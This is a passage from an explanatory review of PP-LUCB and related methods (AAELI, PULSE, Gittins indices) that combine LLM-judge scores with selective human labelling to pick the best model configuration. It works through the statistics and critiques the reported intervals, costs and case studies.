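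For option 2, the judge is wrong by 0.75 on average when the score is low and by 0.5 when it is high. The company should therefore label more of the low-scoring answers, the opposite of what it did. With 1,000 scored answers and about 550 labels, three rules give these standard errors for option 2's mean:

| Labelling rule | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All answers above 0.5 and 10% of the rest | 0.053 |
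| 55% of all answers at random | 0.023 |
| In proportion to the size of the judge's error | 0.020 |

A poor rule for choosing which outputs to label can more than double the standard error, while the best rule here is only slightly better than labelling at random. A plain average of 550 randomly chosen labels, which ignores the scores, would be better still, with a standard error of 0.017, because low scores go with good answers for this option.

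### How PP-LUCB chooses and stops

Ao and colleagues build these ideas into an algorithm called PP-LUCB, short for Prediction-Powered Lower and Upper Confidence Bound. It first evaluates every option once, then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate each option's weighted estimate and a confidence interval around it.
2. Call the option with the highest estimate the leader. Call the option with the highest upper limit among the rest the challenger.
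3. If the leader's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others, stop and choose the leader.
4. Otherwise, draw a new case for the leader and another for the challenger, and have the judge score both outputs.
5. Label each output with a probability proportional to the estimated root mean square residual for similar cases. Scale the probabilities to meet a target rate, such as 10%, and never let one fall below a fixed minimum, π_min.
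6. Update the estimates of the judge's errors from the new labels and return to step 1.

Ordinary 95% intervals are not enough because the company checks its intervals after every round. Each has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned time, but the chance that at least one is wrong grows with every check. PP-LUCB uses *anytime-valid* intervals, which are wide enough to contain the true values at every check simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The company can therefore stop at any time, and PP-LUCB is δ-correct if it runs until the intervals separate.

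The stated interval has two parts, one for the average score and one for the weighted residuals. The half-width of each is

(1.7/n) × √(v × (ln ln 2v + 0.72 ln(5.2/α)))

where α = δ/(2K), v is n/4 for the scores, and v is n/π_min² for the residuals. The second v is much larger because a single label can have a weight of up to 1/π_min. With π_min = 0.1, the residual part is more than twenty times as wide as the score part.

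The method also allows for late reviews. If P reviews of an option are outstanding, its interval widens by P/(π_min × n) on each side, because each missing residual could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

### The simulations

The main simulation has four options with success rates of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A score costs 1 unit and a label costs 20. Ao and colleagues report an average total cost of 809 units when PP-LUCB concentrated labels where the judge was least reliable, compared with 1,552 when it labelled every answer with the same probability. Accuracy was similar. The savings were 48% to 50% for three gaps between the best two options.

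The number of labels saved depends on the simulated judge. Its score was the true outcome plus 0.1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, cut off at 0 and 1. About three quarters of good answers therefore scored exactly 1, and bad ones almost never did. Labeling an answer that scored 1 adds almost no information, so a rule that avoids those answers saves many labels.

In another simulation, half of the cases had a residual variance of 0.25 and the other half 0.05. Learning this difference during the run saved 7.8%, and knowing it from the start saved 21.2%. The second saving is larger than the roughly 13% implied by the variance formula. A third comparison between adaptive and fixed labelling found a saving of about 10%.

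That comparison also included the rule without labels, which followed a misleading proxy and was correct in 0% of runs. The printed set-up cannot have produced this result, because its formula adds the same bias to every option, which would give average scores of about 0.72, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.46, in the correct order. The surrounding text describes a bias that differs between options, so the runs probably used separate values for each option that the paper does not list. Labelling every answer was accurate but used 10,500 units of budget, exactly enough for 500 labelled evaluations.

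### Intervals too wide to stop

The reported costs are hard to reconcile with the stated intervals. Two intervals can separate only when the estimates differ by more than the sum of the half-widths, so each half-width must be about half the gap or less. The next table compares this requirement with the formula. It assumes that PP-LUCB gave all its evaluations to the two leading options, which makes their intervals as narrow as possible, and that π_min was as high as the labelling rate allowed.

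| Experiment | Evaluations of each leading option | Half-width by the formula | Half-width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, uniform 10% labelling | 259 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Two models on maths problems, 10% labelled | 92 | 4.6 | 0.47 |
| Support tickets, 10% labelled | 100 | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| Queue design, 50% labelled | 250 | 0.7 | 0.007 |

True outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so an interval with a half-width of 3 gives no information about them. If the ticket study's 200 evaluations were instead split evenly among its three options, the half-width would be about 5.7. It would be 3.3 even if one option had received all 200. The formal stopping rule could not have been triggered in the first three experiments.

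The maths runs, which compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with gpt-5-nano, nevertheless stopped early. Out of a possible 300 steps, they took an average of 183 with 10% of answers labelled and 93 with about a third labelled. The software must therefore have used narrower intervals than the published ones. Ao and colleagues mention that intervals based on the observed variance can be tighter, but their appendices on the experiments list no other formula. The true means stayed inside the intervals in at least 95% of the maths runs, which is some evidence that the intervals were wide enough, whichever formula produced them. A separate test of the published formula, with 1,000 simulated sequences, covered only unweighted averages.

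At the stated widths, separating the best two ticket configurations would take about 330,000 evaluations of each, and so about 33,000 labels of each. The paper's upper bound on cost has the same weakness. It contains the factor

(1/4 + 1/π_min²) × (price of a score + price of a label × labelling rate)

At prices of 1 and 20, this is about 301 for labelling 10% of outputs and 26 for labelling all of them. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so selective labelling may still save money, but the bound does not prove that it does.

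### Support tickets

The most successful case study used 5,000 customer tickets that support agents had sorted into five priority levels. Each option was a model paired with a prompt. The true outcome was the accuracy of the predicted priority minus a penalty of 0.5 × (output tokens)/300, where tokens are the pieces of text a model writes. Ao and colleagues report that PP-LUCB chose gpt-5-nano with a short prompt in all 40 runs.

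They also report that all three options had an accuracy of about 0.85. The table's last column gives the lowest score that this accuracy allows if an answer uses its full token limit.

| Option | Token limit | Reported score | Lowest score at 0.85 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano, short answer | 20 | 0.852 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, detailed analysis | 200 | 0.284 | 0.52 |
| gpt-5.2-chat, step-by-step reasoning | 300 | 0.682 | 0.35 |

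The best two options are equally accurate, so the 0.17 gap between their scores comes from the token penalty, which can be calculated without a reviewer. The penalty for gpt-5.2-chat was about 0.17, so it would have scored about 0.83 even with perfect accuracy. The company could therefore have settled that comparison by labelling only gpt-5-nano's answers.

DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 0.284 does not fit the reported accuracy. With at most 200 tokens, the penalty is at most 0.33, so its accuracy is at most 0.62. One possible cause is the prompt, which asks for a priority without listing the five levels.

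The judge also had an advantage it would not have in practice. Its instructions included the correct priority for each ticket, and it graded each prediction on a scale almost identical to the accuracy measure. A company that knew the correct priority of every ticket would not need the judge. The maths and queue studies also gave the judge the correct answer, so none of the three studies measured how much a judge helps when it must assess quality without the correct answer.

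The paper's abstract reports a 90% reduction in the cost of human reviews. The 90% is the share of answers that the runs left unlabelled. Any rule that labels 10% of answers would achieve the same reduction, and the study does not compare PP-LUCB with a design that labels a small random sample and ignores the judge.

### Language models and queues

PP-LUCB did much worse on MT-Bench, where the options were six models and the true outcome was whether human reviewers preferred a model's answer to a rival's. The judge did not see the reviewers' verdicts. Ao and colleagues report that PP-LUCB identified the best model, GPT-4, in 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for a random choice.

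| Share of answers labelled | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 20% | 30% | 35% | 45% |

According to the appendix, each labelling rate had ten runs, but ten runs cannot produce the reported shares of 35% and 45%, so the details are unreliable. No run met the stopping rule within 200 steps. Ao and colleagues attribute this to a biased judge and small gaps between the models. Another likely reason is that there were too few labels, because a run that labels 10% of 200 answers has about 20 labels for six models. The company needed about 20 labels for each assistant to compare only two, with a gap of 0.2.

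The last case study used the same tickets but added rules for the order in which staff handle them. Each of its six options combined a routing rule, a prompt and a model. The true outcome weighted accuracy at 50%, meeting response deadlines at 30% and avoiding unnecessary escalation at 20%. Response times came from a simulation. Two options that handled urgent tickets first and used gpt-5-nano tied for best at 0.890. The next two scored about 0.875, and the two with DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 0.83.

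Because of the tie, Ao and colleagues counted either of the top two as correct. By that measure, accuracy rose from 75% when the runs labelled about 6% of outputs to 85% when they labelled half. With 100 runs at each rate, this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The text reports 400 runs in total, while the appendix gives 344. Every run continued to the limit of 500 steps, so the stopping rule never affected the outcome. A wrong choice usually made little difference, since the second pair of options was only about 0.015 worse.

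At the highest labelling rate, the runs also picked one of the two tied options 83% of the time and the other, which the study counted as the exact best, only 2% of the time. If no statistical signal could separate the two, as Ao and colleagues say, each should have won about equally often. Something in the judge's scores or the software must have favoured one of them.

### Narrower intervals from adaptive labelling

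*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that intervals can be both anytime-valid and practical. Its newer method, AAELI, estimates the mean of human labels from several judges' scores and a limited number of human reviews. It assumes that cases are drawn independently from a fixed source and that every case has at least a set minimum chance of review. The judges may be biased, and their errors may be correlated.

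AAELI differs from PP-LUCB in which answers it labels. It first reviews cases at random until it has enough labels (30 in the experiments) and learns to predict the human label from the judges' scores. It then labels answers in proportion to how uncertain the human label remains after that prediction. Suppose a judge overrates every answer from one option by exactly 0.3. PP-LUCB's rule treats all those answers as unreliable because their residuals are large, whereas AAELI can learn the constant error and label other answers instead.

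The intervals come from an imaginary betting game. For each possible value of the mean, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong, using only past data to choose each bet. If the value is right, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The 95% interval excludes every value against which the gambler has reached $20. Because the 5% limit applies to the whole game, the company can check the interval after every label. The interval narrows faster when the labels vary little, because the gambler can then win more quickly against wrong values.

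In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between language models' answers, Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 0.10 wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. The formula stated for PP-LUCB would need roughly 86,000 at a labelling rate of 10%, because it always allows for the largest possible residual.

AAELI estimates one mean and does not choose between options. A company could run it separately for each assistant, give each run half of the allowed error probability, and stop when the two intervals no longer overlap. If each assistant needed as many labels as Chatbot Arena did, detecting a gap of a little over 0.1 would take at least 1,740 labels in total.

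### Predicting results on a fixed benchmark

Inverse probability weighting can also reduce the number of model runs needed when the true outcome is easy to check. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) looks for the best of many models on a fixed benchmark. An automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and the paper treats this mark as the true outcome. Its easily computed proxy predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly.

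The predictions come from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Models often have similar strengths, so *low-rank factorisation* can predict much of the table from a few numbers for each model and each question. The algorithm, PULSE, learns the numbers for the questions from earlier models' results, and the numbers for the new models as it tests them.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model has answered 14 of its first 20 correctly. PULSE predicts a total of 52 correct answers on the other 80. It then picks one of those 80 at random, for which it had predicted a 70% chance of a correct answer. The chance of picking that question was 1/80, so the residual gets a weight of 80:

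- If the answer is right, the estimate is (14 + 52 + 80 × 0.3)/100 = 0.90.
- If it is wrong, the estimate is (14 + 52 − 80 × 0.7)/100 = 0.10.

A single estimate like this is very noisy, but it is right on average even if the predictions are poor. PULSE averages the estimates from many steps and can give the predictions less weight when they don't help. It always draws new questions at random, so it avoids the biased selection in Theorem 3.5.

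Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on six benchmarks, two of which covered about 2,200 models each. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model runs to find the best model 95% of the time than UCB-E, a standard bandit algorithm that doesn't use predictions. PULSE assumes a single best model and works within a fixed budget, whereas PP-LUCB uses a stopping rule. PULSE also needs a finite set of questions, while PP-LUCB is designed for a continuing stream of new cases.

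*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) uses no predicted scores. Its method weighs the possible benefit of each further test against its price. It often found a configuration close to the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. Like PULSE, it finds the best option on the benchmark, which may not be the best one for customers.
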